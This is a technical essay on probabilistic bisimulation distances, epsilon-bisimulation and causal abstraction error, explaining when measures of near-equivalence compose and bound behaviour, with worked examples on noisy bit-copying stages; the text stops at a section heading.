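# Bisimulation Distances and Causal Abstraction Error: Which Measures of Near-Equivalence Compose and Bound Behaviour

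## What would it mean for two systems to be nearly the same?

A behavioural equivalence is a rule for deciding whether two systems count as the same based on what they do, regardless of how they are built. Program verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software and hardware, uses such rules to replace a large probabilistic system with a smaller one before checking it. Causal abstraction theory has the related aim of defining when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use it to support claims that a trained network implements some simple algorithm.

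Exact agreement is rare in both fields, so both have measures of near-agreement. Verification has bisimulation distances and approximate simulation relations, and causal abstraction has several definitions of abstraction error. Each gives a number, which is of little use until we know what it implies. Suppose a small model is within 0.05 of a large one. It depends on the measure whether a further simplification within 0.05 of the small model is still close to the large one, whether a row of fifty such components is still close to its simplified version, and whether 0.05 rules out anything the large system might do.

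### Chains of states

A Markov chain is a finite set of states, each with a probability distribution over the next state. The map from states to these distributions is an example of a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns each input value a probability distribution over output values. A labelled Markov chain also gives every state a label, and an outside observer sees only the labels.

The standard exact equivalence for these chains is bisimulation, a relation in which related states have the same label and move with equal probability to related states. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them, even if they have no successors in common. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two states have different successors, but both move with probability ½ into one group of equivalent states and with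 probability ½ into another. Verification tools merge bisimilar states, which often shortens the checking.

Probabilistic bisimilarity requires exactly equal probabilities, but transition probabilities usually come from experiments, so they are approximations. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with coins. One chain tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Another does the same with a coin that lands tails with probability 0.5 + ε. The starting states are bisimilar at ε = 0 but not at any larger ε, even one in a billion, where no practical observer could tell the two chains apart.

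Exact equivalence can matter because even a tiny numerical difference can change long-run behaviour, as another pair of coins from the same paper shows. One chain shows heads forever. The other also shows heads, but at each step it moves to tails with probability ε. The chains are bisimilar when ε = 0. For any positive ε, however small, the probability of ever seeing tails in an unlimited run is 0 in the first chain and 1 in the second, which is the largest difference possible.

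*Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) identifies pairs of states that stay bisimilar however the transition probabilities change, as long as no new transitions appear. It also proves that if a pair stays bisimilar under all sufficiently small changes of this kind, it stays bisimilar under all of them. So if an equivalence depends on particular probabilities, an arbitrarily small change to them can break it. This applies to most of the equivalences anyone would hope to find in measured or learned systems.

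### Causal models and the maps between them

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation or kernel, in which an experimenter can set any variable from outside. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) gives the example of a room with two air conditioners and a thermometer. The variables are the two air conditioners' settings and the temperature reading, which depends on those settings.

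An intervention replaces the equations of chosen variables with constants and lets the rest of the model respond. Holding a lighter under the thermometer is an intervention on the reading, and the high reading it produces tells us nothing about the air conditioners, although observing a high reading without intervening would. A causal model therefore describes a family of distributions, one for each intervention, whereas a labelled Markov chain started in a given state has one distribution over its runs.

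To compare a detailed model with a coarse one, we need an abstraction map τ, a function that sends low-level states to high-level states. The working example in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) comes from climate science. The low-level variables are wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid over the equatorial Pacific. The high-level model has one variable that summarises the winds and another that summarises the temperatures, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño.

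Interventions need translating too, but they do not always correspond exactly. An experimenter who sets half the variables in a cluster has only partly fixed the high-level variable that stands for the cluster. It is also unclear what some high-level interventions would mean, such as changing the temperature under the ideal gas law while holding pressure and volume constant. Beckers and colleagues therefore give each model a set of allowed interventions, and two models have to agree only on those. A narrower set makes agreement easier to reach but less informative.

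A high-level model is an exact abstraction of a low-level model if two procedures give the same high-level state for any background conditions and any allowed intervention. The first runs the low-level model and applies τ to the result. The second translates the conditions and the intervention to the high level, then runs the high-level model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe exact abstractions of this sort as "all-or-nothing notions". Real abstractions are seldom exact. The El Niño model gave informative predictions that only approximated the outcomes, and Beckers and colleagues point out that the ideal gas law is also inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful.

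### A neural network read both ways

A layered neural network fits either description. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) treats each layer as a function from the previous layer's activations to its own. A neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The network is the composition of its layers, so it can be read as a chain in which the state is the current list of activations and each layer is one move. The moves are usually deterministic, meaning the kernel puts probability 1 on a single output. Unlike the states of the finite chains above, these states are lists of real numbers.

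Prabhakar's version of bisimulation groups neurons within a layer. Two neurons may share a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. Merging each group into a single neuron leaves the network's input-output function unchanged. But in many networks few neurons can be merged under this exact definition, so Prabhakar relaxes it to let biases and weight totals differ by a small amount.

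The same network is also a causal model. Each neuron is a variable, and its weighted sum and activation function make up its equation. *Parasite Features* (2026) represents deep networks as acyclic causal graphs this way, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) takes the abstraction map to be a function from the network's hidden states to the states of an algorithm. The causal reading adds interventions, in which an experimenter overwrites an activation partway through a run, for instance with its value on another input, and observes the effect on later layers. This can put the network into combinations of activations that no ordinary input produces. Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's internal variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with weather or brains.

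### Three distances between distributions

Nearly every measure in either field rests on some distance between probability distributions. Three of them recur.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.55 are at total variation distance 0.05. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (2014) applies this distance to events that are sets of infinite label sequences, which makes the measure very demanding. If the same two coins are tossed forever, the distance between their distributions over sequences is 1, because the long-run share of heads distinguishes the coins.

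Kantorovich distance, also called 1-Wasserstein, is the least average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into another. It needs a distance between outcomes to begin with. To compute it, one considers the couplings of the two distributions, meaning the joint distributions that have the two as their marginals. Each coupling is a plan for matching the probability in one with the probability in the other:

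K(P, Q) = min over couplings ω of Σ ω(x, y) · d(x, y)

For the two coins, 0.05 of probability has to move from tails to heads. If heads and tails are 1 apart, the Kantorovich distance is 0.05, the same as total variation. If they are 10 apart, it is 0.5. Rischel and Weichwald give an example with two outcomes, 1 and 2, where one distribution puts all its probability on 1 and the other puts all of it on 2. Doubling the gap between the outcomes doubles the Kantorovich distance, though the probabilities stay the same.

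The last of the three comes from information theory. Flip a fair coin to choose between P and Q, draw one sample from the chosen distribution, and show the sample to someone who did not see the flip. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the information, in bits, that the sample gives about which distribution it came from. In terms of entropy H,

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

and the Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root. The root is there so that the triangle inequality holds. For the fair coin and the 0.55 coin the distance is about 0.043. Now compare a device that never fails with one that fails 5% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.05 again, but the Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.160, since a single failure settles which device it was.

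Rischel and Weichwald prefer the Jensen-Shannon distance for causal models because it doesn't require deciding in advance how far apart the outcomes are. Beckers and colleagues define their error using a chosen metric, which lets the modeller give more weight to the differences that matter for the task. Both approaches have merit, since an error of one degree is as detectable as an error of fifty degrees, but few people would consider them equally bad.

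These are distances between distributions, and a distance between systems takes further steps to define. Verification researchers generally want a pseudometric, which obeys symmetry and the triangle inequality but may be zero between different things. van Breugel, Sharma and Worrell (2008) explain in *Approximating a Behavioural Pseudometric Without Discount for Probabilistic Systems* that different states of a system may behave identically, and their behavioural distance should then be zero. The best-known such pseudometric, the bisimilarity distance, uses the Kantorovich distance at every step. The usual distance between two kernels is simpler. It is the largest distance, over all inputs, between their output distributions.

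### A running example: two noisy stages

We can try out the measures on a small system that receives two bits, a and b. Stage 1 computes their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, and writes the result to a bit x. Stage 2 copies x to a final bit y. Each stage independently flips its output with probability 0.05. The high-level model has the same two stages without the flips, so the abstraction map leaves every bit unchanged.

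The final bit is wrong when exactly one stage flips, which has probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. At least one flip occurs with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The difference of 0.0025 is the probability that both stages flip and the errors cancel. Someone must see x, not just y, to detect those runs.

These are the distances from the flawless model for any fixed input. The Kantorovich distance here uses the number of bits in which two outcomes differ as the distance between them.

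| What is compared | Total variation | Kantorovich | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of one stage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.160 |
| Final bit y | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.222 |
| Both bits, x and y | 0.0975 | 0.145 | 0.225 |

The system can be treated as a chain that moves from the pair (a, b) to x and then to y. Treating it as a causal model also allows an experimenter to set x directly. If the experimenter sets x to 1, stage 1 no longer has any influence, and y is wrong with probability 0.05 instead of 0.095. The definition of an error measure for causal models has to specify which of these situations the measure covers.

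The example is mild because a bit is either right or wrong, so no stage can magnify a small discrepancy into a large one the way layers that work on real numbers can.

### Three tests

Composition across levels means abstracting a first model into a second, and the second into a coarser third. If the second model is within e₁ of the first, and the third within e₂ of the second, then with a good measure the third is within e₁ + e₂ of the first, or within some other known function of the two errors. In the running example, the third model might drop x and compute y directly from a and b. Modellers nearly always simplify in stages like this, and Rischel and Weichwald argue that without such a bound, checking each model against its predecessor is little evidence of how well the last one matches the first.

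Composition across components means connecting parts in series or in parallel, as network layers are. An operator that combines components is non-expansive if the distance between two combined systems is at most the sum of the distances between their corresponding parts. The two noisy stages satisfy this bound under total variation, since each contributes 0.05 and the total of 0.0975 is below 0.1. Real-valued layers are harder because of the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a map can stretch a distance. Prabhakar notes that many common activation functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the weights can still increase error. For example, a layer that doubles its inputs also doubles any error in them.

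The remaining test is whether the error bounds the difference in behaviour. For a stated class of events, such as "the final bit is wrong", the probabilities in the two systems should differ by no more than a known function of the error. Total variation passes this test by definition for the events it covers. A comparison of single steps may not. The coin that almost never lands tails differs from one that never does by only ε at each step, but the probability of eventually seeing tails differs by 1. Any such bound therefore needs a time horizon, or a reason why none is necessary. For causal models, it also needs a stated set of interventions on which it holds.

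## How does a bisimilarity distance turn behaviour into a number?

The bisimilarity distance comes from relaxing the equal-probability condition in the definition of probabilistic bisimulation, which Larsen and Skou introduced in 1989. This condition is easier to relax when it is stated with couplings, as a requirement that some coupling of the two next-step distributions put all its probability on related pairs. *Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation* (Deng and Du, 2018) proves that the two versions of the condition are equivalent whenever the relation is an equivalence relation.

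Suppose one copying stage flips its bit with probability 0.05, another does so with probability 0.05 + 10⁻⁹, and both receive a 1. The second stage outputs 0 slightly more often, so every coupling must pair a 0 with a 1 with probability at least 10⁻⁹. Those outputs have different labels, so the two stages are not bisimilar. The conclusion would be the same if the mismatched probability were one half. The bisimilarity distance instead allows mismatched pairs and adds up their probability.

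Giacalone, Jou and Smolka proposed in 1990 reasoning about probabilistic systems with distances instead of equivalences. In 1999, Desharnais, Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden defined the bisimilarity distance using logical formulas that take values between 0 and 1. van Breugel and Worrell later showed that the distance is also the solution of an equation, and most current papers start from that equation.

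### The equation

Write ℓ(s) for the label of state s, τ(s) for the distribution over its next state, and λ for a discount factor, a number above 0 and at most 1. The distance d satisfies

d(s, t) = 1 if ℓ(s) ≠ ℓ(t)

d(s, t) = λ · K_d(τ(s), τ(t)) otherwise

where K_d is the Kantorovich distance that uses d itself as the distance between outcomes. So two states with different labels are as far apart as possible, and two states with the same label are as far apart as their successors are, on average, under the best matching. The definition is circular, because d appears on both sides. But in a system that finishes after a few steps, we can work backwards from the end.

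The two noisy stages are such a system. Fix an input where a and b differ, so the correct value is 1 at both stages, and set λ = 1. Label each state with its stage and its bit. Let the flawless chain and the noisy chain share their final states, y = 1 and y = 0, each of which loops to itself.

After stage 1, both chains hold x = 1. The flawless chain then moves to y = 1, while the noisy one moves to y = 1 with probability 0.95 and to y = 0 with probability 0.05. Only one coupling exists, because the flawless chain has a single next state. This coupling matches y = 1 with itself, at distance 0, and y = 1 with y = 0, at distance 1. The distance between the two middle states is therefore 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

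From its starting state, the noisy chain moves to x = 0 with probability 0.05. That state is at distance 1 from the flawless chain's x = 1 because their labels differ. With probability 0.95 the noisy chain moves to its own x = 1, which is at distance 0.05 from the flawless chain's x = 1. The distance between the starting states is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, which is the probability of at least one flip.

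The labels determine which differences count. If the observer cannot see x, the states x = 0 and x = 1 have the same label, and their distance depends on what happens next. The noisy chain goes from x = 0 to y = 0 with probability 0.95, so the distance between x = 1 in the flawless chain and x = 0 in the noisy chain falls from 1 to 0.95. The distance between the starting states is then 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which excludes the runs where two flips cancel.

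Some systems also make choices that no probability governs, such as which of several processes runs next. A state of a probabilistic automaton may therefore offer several next-step distributions. Deng and co-authors extended the distance to such systems in 2006 using the Hausdorff distance, which matches each distribution that either state offers with the nearest one that the other offers, then takes the largest gap. *Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances for Probabilistic Automata* (Bacci, Bacci and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two gamblers bet on a football match. Each can pick either team outright or toss a coin, and one gambler's coin lands heads slightly more often than the other's. Every option open to one gambler has a close match among the other's, and the distance between the gamblers is 1/100.

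### Why the smallest solution?

When a system can run for ever, the equation may have more than one solution. Take two separate states with the same label, each of which loops to itself with probability 1. Without a discount the equation for this pair is d(s, t) = d(s, t), and every number from 0 to 1 satisfies it. The states are bisimilar, so the only sensible answer is 0. For this reason the bisimilarity distance is the least solution. One always exists, because increasing d on any pair never decreases the right-hand side of the equation, and the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees a least solution under that condition. (van Breugel and colleagues reverse the ordering and speak of the greatest solution, but they mean the same distance.)

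The least solution can also be built from below by setting every distance to 0 and then repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. The first round gives distance 1 to pairs with different labels, the second adds differences that appear after one step, and so on. These rounds converge to the distance, though some pairs reach theirs only in the limit. Turkenburg, Beohar and colleagues (2025) use this convergence in *Constructing Witnesses for Lower Bounds on Behavioural Distances*.

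Without a discount, the distance is the probability that the labels of the two chains ever differ when the chains run side by side, with their moves coupled at every step to keep the labels the same for as long as possible. Fatmi and colleagues use this interpretation in their 2026 paper.

### The same distance from formulas

Desharnais and her co-authors started from a logic whose formulas take a value between 0 and 1 in each state, roughly the probability that the formula is true there. For labelled chains the logic needs only a few constructions:

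- A label has value 1 in states that carry it and 0 elsewhere.
- "Next φ" has the expected value of φ at the next state, multiplied by λ.
- "Not φ" has 1 minus the value of φ.
- "φ or ψ" has the larger of the two values.
- "φ minus q" has the value of φ reduced by a constant q, but never below 0.

The distance between two states is the largest amount by which any formula's value differs between them, or the limit of such differences if no single formula reaches it. For the noisy stages, the formula "next (x = 0, or next y = 0)" accounts for the whole distance. Its value is 0 at the flawless start and 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975 at the noisy start. Unlike the number alone, a formula also describes how the two states' behaviour differs.

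The two definitions agree because the Kantorovich distance has a second form, as a maximum:

K_d(P, Q) = max over f of Σ f(u) · (P(u) − Q(u))

Here f ranges over the functions from states to [0, 1] that are non-expansive, meaning that f(u) and f(v) never differ by more than d(u, v). Every formula defines such a function, because none of the constructions can separate two states by more than their distance. So no formula gives a difference larger than d. Formulas can also approximate the best f as closely as we like.

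An earlier logic for systems with choices allowed every non-expansive operation on [0, 1] as a connective. Deng, Du and Gebler (2018), in *Modal Characterisations of Behavioral Pseudometrics*, show that negation and subtraction of a constant suffice alongside the usual connectives. In one of their examples, a system chooses between two random moves, each of which leads to action a or action b, with probability 0.2 for the less likely action. A second system has the same two moves and a third move that makes a and b equally likely. One formula takes the smaller of the two actions' probabilities and maximises it over the available moves. Its value is 0.2 in the first system and 0.5 in the second, and the difference of 0.3 is the distance between the systems.

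### A copying stage that never stops

Now let the copying stage repeat for ever. The flawless chain holds a 1 and keeps it. The noisy chain starts with a 1 and flips its bit with probability p at each step. As long as both hold a 1, the distance d between them satisfies

d = λ · (p + (1 − p) · d), which gives d = λp / (1 − λ(1 − p)) when λ is below 1 or p is above 0.

Without a discount and with p above 0, the only solution is d = 1. A flip is certain to happen eventually, as with the coin that almost never lands tails. With p = 0, the equation becomes d = d, and the least solution is 0. The distance therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as p rises above 0.

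With λ = 0.9 and p = 0.05, the formula gives 0.045/0.145, or about 0.31. This is the probability that a flip occurs before the run ends, if the run has a 0.1 probability of ending before each step. Such a run lasts nine steps on average, so for small p the distance is about 9p.

| Flip rate p | No discount | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.0089 |
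| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000099 | 0.000009 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discounting removes the jump in every finite chain. Suppose each state's next-step distribution changes by at most η in total variation. A short calculation with the triangle inequality shows that no discounted distance then changes by more than 2λη/(1 − λ), which is 18η when λ = 0.9. The bound grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

Discounting makes late differences hardly count. If two systems behave identically for 49 steps and then certainly differ at the fiftieth, their distance with λ = 0.9 is about 0.005. van Breugel and colleagues argue that we may care equally about early and late differences in systems meant to run forever, which is a reason not to discount. I see no general answer to which is better, since a discount in effect reflects an assumption about how long the system will run. A discounted distance is hard to interpret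 unless its λ is reported with it.

### When does the undiscounted distance jump?

The jump is a practical problem when the probabilities are estimates. The 2026 paper by Fatmi and colleagues opens with a chain in which a state s is at distance 0.05 from each of two others, t and u. Suppose an engineer wants to know the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled orange from each of the three states, and can accept an error of 0.1. The distance bounds the difference in this probability, so if the distances are exact, the engineer can compute the probability for s and use it for t and u as well. If the transition probabilities are off by a small ε, the distance between s and t grows in proportion to ε and stays below 0.1 as long as ε is below 0.05. But the distance between s and u is 1 for every positive ε, so the engineer's figure for u may be badly wrong.

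The paper gives an exact condition for telling these cases apart. When the two chains again run side by side, the probability that they ever enter the same state is at most 1 − d, whatever couplings we choose. The distance is continuous, meaning that small enough changes to the transition probabilities change it only slightly, exactly when some choice of couplings makes this probability equal to 1 − d. Under those couplings, with probability 1, the chains either show a difference or enter the same state.

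Merging matters because a changed transition probability affects both chains equally once they are in the same state, so they can stay together. Runs that neither merge nor show different labels stay forever among pairs of distinct states that are bisimilar only because certain probabilities are exactly equal. A small change to those probabilities can give such a pair a small chance of showing different labels at each visit, and over infinitely many visits the probability of a difference can reach 1.

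The flawless copier and the noisy one at p = 0 are such a pair. They loop side by side and never merge, so the merging probability is 0 where continuity requires 1. The distance is continuous for the two-stage system, because its chains reach the same final state without any earlier difference with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, which is exactly 1 − 0.0975. If each chain instead had its own copies of the final states, the distance would still be 0.0975 but would no longer be continuous, since a tiny probability of moving from one copy of y = 1 to a state with another label would raise it to 1.

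The leak in that last case is a transition that did not exist before. Fatmi and colleagues deliberately allow such changes, to be cautious, and leave for future work the case where the set of possible transitions is known and fixed. The distance can still jump when that set is fixed. The 2025 paper by Fatmi and colleagues compares a fair coin tossed forever with a coin that lands tails with probability 0.5 + ε. No transition appears or disappears as ε changes, yet the distance is 0 at ε = 0 and 1 for any positive ε, because the long-run share of tails again distinguishes the coins. If both coins instead stop at the first tail, in a shared final state, the distance is ε/(0.5 + ε), which shrinks to 0 with ε.

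The distance can jump up but not down. The 2025 paper proves that a small enough change in the probabilities lowers it by at most a small amount, so a distance computed from slightly wrong estimates may be far too low but not far too high. The distance can also jump for pairs that were not bisimilar to begin with, and in one example from the 2026 paper it goes from ¼ to ¾. There is no general bound yet on the size of a jump.

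The condition takes polynomial time to check, and the researchers built the check into PRISM, a widely used open-source tool for verifying probabilistic models. When they ran it on standard benchmarks, the distance was continuous for every pair of states in many of them. It was continuous for 94.6% of pairs in a model called *oscillators*, but for only 8.3% in one version of *brp*, a communication protocol. I think these results strongly support running the check whenever the probabilities come from data, especially as it usually took no longer than computing the distance.

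### What does it cost to compute?

With a discount, the distance is easy to approximate. A formula with n nested "next" operators can add at most λⁿ to the difference that shallower formulas detect, so 44 levels are enough for an accuracy of 0.01 when λ = 0.9. Without a discount, there is no such cut-off. In 2008, van Breugel and colleagues found the first method for that case, which turns the problem into statements about real numbers that Tarski's decision procedure can settle. According to Bacci and colleagues, a later implementation took about 66 hours for chains of 82 states.

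Chen, van Breugel and Worrell proved in 2012 that the exact distance between states of a finite Markov chain can be computed in polynomial time. They expressed it as a linear program, which optimises a sum subject to linear constraints. Because the program may have exponentially many constraints, the usual fast solvers are ruled out and the ellipsoid method has to be used instead. *On-the-Fly Computation of Bisimilarity Distances* (Bacci, Bacci and colleagues, 2017) quotes a textbook verdict that experiments with this method are "very discouraging".

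Their own algorithm picks a coupling for each pair of states and computes the probability of a difference under that choice, which is never lower than the true distance. It then replaces couplings wherever doing so lowers this probability. When no replacement lowers it further, the probability equals the distance. The algorithm visits only the pairs that affect the distance between the states in question. The 2017 paper applies it to chains that also have random waiting times, and on randomly generated examples it was orders of magnitude faster than both linear programming and simple iteration.

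For probabilistic automata, the discounted distance can be computed exactly in polynomial time. Without a discount, deciding whether the distance is below a given threshold is in both NP and coNP, so either answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Bacci and colleagues (2019) treat the distance as the value of a game in which one player chooses which moves to compare, trying to expose a difference in labels, and the other chooses couplings to avoid one. A standard method for solving such games assumes that every play ends, which may not hold without a discount, so they added an extra update and a new stopping rule. Their algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, but on random automata it outperformed an iterative method for the discounted distance that has a polynomial guarantee.

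All of this remains feasible only for small systems. In the 2026 benchmarks, the largest chain with reported times had 173 states. Size is also a poor predictor of running time, since that chain took about 22 seconds while another with 41 states took 312 seconds.

### Proving that two states are at least so far apart

Upper bounds on the distance are easy to certify because any choice of couplings gives one, and a reader can check the resulting probability. Lower bounds are harder to certify because they must hold for every choice of couplings. The repeated rounds from zero give lower bounds, but running them in full means updating every pair of states, including irrelevant ones.

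Turkenburg and colleagues offer a set of rules for proving that two states are at least a given distance apart. Under one rule, states with different labels are at least 1 apart. The main rule is based on the maximum form of the Kantorovich distance. To apply it to states s and t, one assigns each of their successors a number between 0 and 1 and proves that any two successors are at least as far apart as their numbers are. If the expected number after a step from s exceeds the expected number after a step from t by ε or more, then s and t are at least ε apart.

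For the noisy stages, we assign 0 to the flawless x = 1, 0.05 to the noisy x = 1, and 1 to the noisy x = 0. Because of its label, the x = 0 state is at least 1 from both other states. Applying the main rule once more, to stage 2, shows that the two x = 1 states are at least 0.05 apart. The expected numbers at the start are 0.0975 for the noisy chain and 0 for the flawless one, which proves the full distance of 0.0975.

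Every bound that these rules prove is correct, and for any pair of states they can prove bounds as close to the true distance as desired. Proofs involve only the direct successors to which the two states give different probabilities, so they stay finite even when the system has infinitely many states. Each proof can be converted into a formula that shows the same difference, and vice versa. Earlier work by Rady and van Breugel constructed such formulas only for finite systems, and the new formulas are smaller in many examples.

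Turkenburg and colleagues also show that a finite proof cannot always reach the exact distance. For the endless copier with p = 0.05, n uses of the main rule prove a lower bound of 1 − 0.95ⁿ on the distance. It takes 90 uses to prove that the chains are at least 0.99 apart, and no finite number of uses proves that they are 1 apart.

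## How far can two approximately bisimilar systems differ in what they do?

The endless copier that flips its bit with probability 0.05 is at distance 1 from the flawless one, although the two differ by only 0.05 at any single step. An ε-bisimulation captures this per-step difference by allowing matched transition probabilities to differ by up to ε. Desharnais, Laviolette and Tracol introduced it in 2008, and Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, worked out what it implies for observable behaviour.

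### One tolerance for every step

A symmetric relation R between states is an ε-bisimulation if any two related states s and t have the same label and, for every set A of states,

τ(s)(A) ≤ τ(t)(R(A)) + ε

where R(A) is the set of states related to some state in A. In terms of couplings, some matching of the two next-step distributions must put at least 1 − ε of the probability on related pairs. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, prove a version of this equivalence. The noisy two-stage system and its flawless model are 0.05-bisimilar, because at each stage 0.95 of the probability goes to the matching bit.

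The tolerance ε applies separately at each step, whereas the bisimilarity distance is one number for the whole future. The distance also weights differences by their probability, while ε reflects the worst related pair. For example, suppose a copier visibly sends one input in ten through a backup stage that flips bits with probability 0.1, and copies all other inputs perfectly. Its undiscounted distance from a copier with the same routing and no flips is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the two are ε-bisimilar only if ε is at least 0.1. If R relates the two backup stages, their output probabilities differ by 0.1, and if it doesn't, the 0.1 probability of entering them has no match.

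Some papers use a weaker definition, which compares probabilities only for sets that contain every state related to their members. Bian and Abate show that it permits almost any difference in behaviour. Suppose ε = 0.05 and there are 21 states, t₀ to t₂₀, where tₖ moves to a goal state with probability k/20. Neighbours differ by 0.05, so a relation may link each state to the next, and any set the definition compares then contains all 21 states or none. Now suppose one further state always moves to t₂₀ and another always moves to t₀. Both move into the set of 21 with probability 1, so the weaker definition allows them to be related, yet the first reaches the goal within two steps with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. The full definition rules this pair out because a move to t₂₀ needs a matching move to t₂₀ or t₁₉.

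### The bound over k steps

If two states are ε-bisimilar, Bian and Abate prove, then the probabilities they give to any event that depends only on the labels seen in the first k steps differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The proof is by induction. With no steps taken, the only label is the starting one, which related states share. The inductive hypothesis is that related states differ by at most δ = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹ over k − 1 steps. After one step from two related states, at least 1 − ε of the probability lands on related pairs, which differ by at most δ over the remaining steps. The rest of the probability, at most ε, may lead to completely different behaviour. The total difference over k steps is therefore at most ε + (1 − ε)δ, which equals the bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The hard part is splitting the probability so that related states line up, which Bian and Abate do with an extension of Hall's matching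 theorem. Their proof also covers uncountable state spaces.

| Steps k | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0975 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.923 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.095 |

The bound is at most kε, and is close to kε when kε is small. It also limits how well an observer can tell the systems apart. If a fair coin decides which system runs, an ideal observer who sees k steps guesses correctly with probability ½ plus half the total variation distance. At ε = 0.05, this probability is at most 0.549 after two steps but can reach 0.997 after a hundred.

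No smaller function of ε and k would be correct for all systems, because the endless copiers reach the bound at every k. The flawless copier has probability 0 of flipping within k steps, while a copier that flips with probability ε at each step has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ of doing so.

Many pairs are much closer than the bound allows. In one of Bian and Abate's examples, a state moves to a middle state, which then leads to b or c with probability ½ each. In another state, the random choice comes a step earlier, between a middle state that always leads to b and one that always leads to c. Both starting states produce the same label sequences with the same probabilities. But the first middle state differs from either of the other two by ½ in its next-step probabilities, so the starting states are not ε-bisimilar for any ε below ½. At ε = ½ and k = 2 the bound is 0.75, while the true difference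 is 0. A large ε is therefore no evidence that two systems behave differently.

The bound can still be useful in practice. Bian and Abate apply it to a weather model whose state records whether it rained and the humidity, which is a real number. They divide the humidity range into 1,000 intervals, which gives 2,000 states, and compute the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three as 0.365437. They give an error margin of 0.003, based on ε = 0.001 and three steps, but their theorem about this grid guarantees only ε = 0.002, which would make the margin 0.006. The exact probability is 0.365845, so the actual error was about 0.0004.

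### Events without a deadline

For any positive ε, the bound approaches 1 as k grows, so it doesn't usefully limit how far the two systems can differ in the probability that something ever happens. Spork and colleagues trace the problem to relations that pair a state that can reach the goal with one that cannot. The endless copiers are such a pair if the goal is a flipped bit.

The remedy is to give a separate label f to exactly the states from which the goal is unreachable. Tools that compute reachability probabilities usually look for these states anyway. The flawless copier then has the label f and the noisy one does not, so no ε relates them. If the goal states have the label g, any two ε-bisimilar states s and t now satisfy

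|Pr(s reaches g) − Pr(t reaches g)| ≤ ε · E(N)

where N is the number of steps a run from s takes to reach g or f. Haesaert and colleagues proved this bound in work on control. As long as two coupled runs stay on related pairs, they show the same labels, so they reach g or f at the same moment. Each step before then adds at most ε to the probability of losing the match. In a finite chain E(N) is always finite, because every state without the label f can still reach the goal.

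Spork and colleagues show that this bound is tight too. Let s reach g with probability p/2 at each step, reach f with probability p/2, and otherwise stay put. Let t do the same, but with ε of the probability moved from g to f. State s eventually reaches g with probability ½ and t with probability ½ − ε/p, and both take 1/p steps on average. With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, a run lasts 100 steps on average and the probabilities of reaching g differ by 0.1, which equals the bound.

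Haesaert and colleagues' version applies to reaching a goal and to any other property that a finite automaton can confirm from a finite part of the run, such as a request eventually followed by a reply.

### When one high-level step takes several low-level steps

A high-level model often does in one step what the low-level system does in several. Suppose the low-level copier performs ten internal operations before it writes its output, with the same label throughout. No ε below 1 relates it to a one-step copier, because after one step only the one-step copier has produced an output.

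Spork and colleagues define two relaxations for such cases. Weak ε-bisimulation compares the probabilities of reaching a set of states before any other label appears. Branching ε-bisimulation sorts states into equivalence classes and compares the probabilities that a run reaches a set of states before going anywhere else outside its current class. Both ignore how long the run takes to reach the set.

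The reachability bound also holds for weak ε-bisimulation if N is replaced by the expected number of label changes, and for branching ε-bisimulation on a finite chain if N is replaced by the expected number of class changes. The ten-operation copier changes its label once, so its single output counts once instead of ten times.

The saving comes with a larger ε, which now has to cover all ten operations. If each one corrupts the bit irreparably with probability 0.005, then ε must be about 0.049. The tight example from the last section works the same way. There, s and t are 0.001-bisimilar and take 100 steps on average, whereas in the weak and branching senses they are only 0.1-bisimilar but change label once. Multiplying ε by the number of steps or label changes gives 0.1 in both cases. The advantage of the relaxed definitions is that they make it possible to compare systems that run at different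 speeds.

Weak and branching ε-bisimilarity do not preserve timing, so two weakly bisimilar systems may differ completely in whether an output appears within three steps. Computing the largest ordinary ε-bisimulation on n states takes polynomial time, of order n⁷, whereas deciding whether two given states are branching ε-bisimilar is NP-complete. The complexity of the weak version is still open.

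### What the bisimilarity distance guarantees

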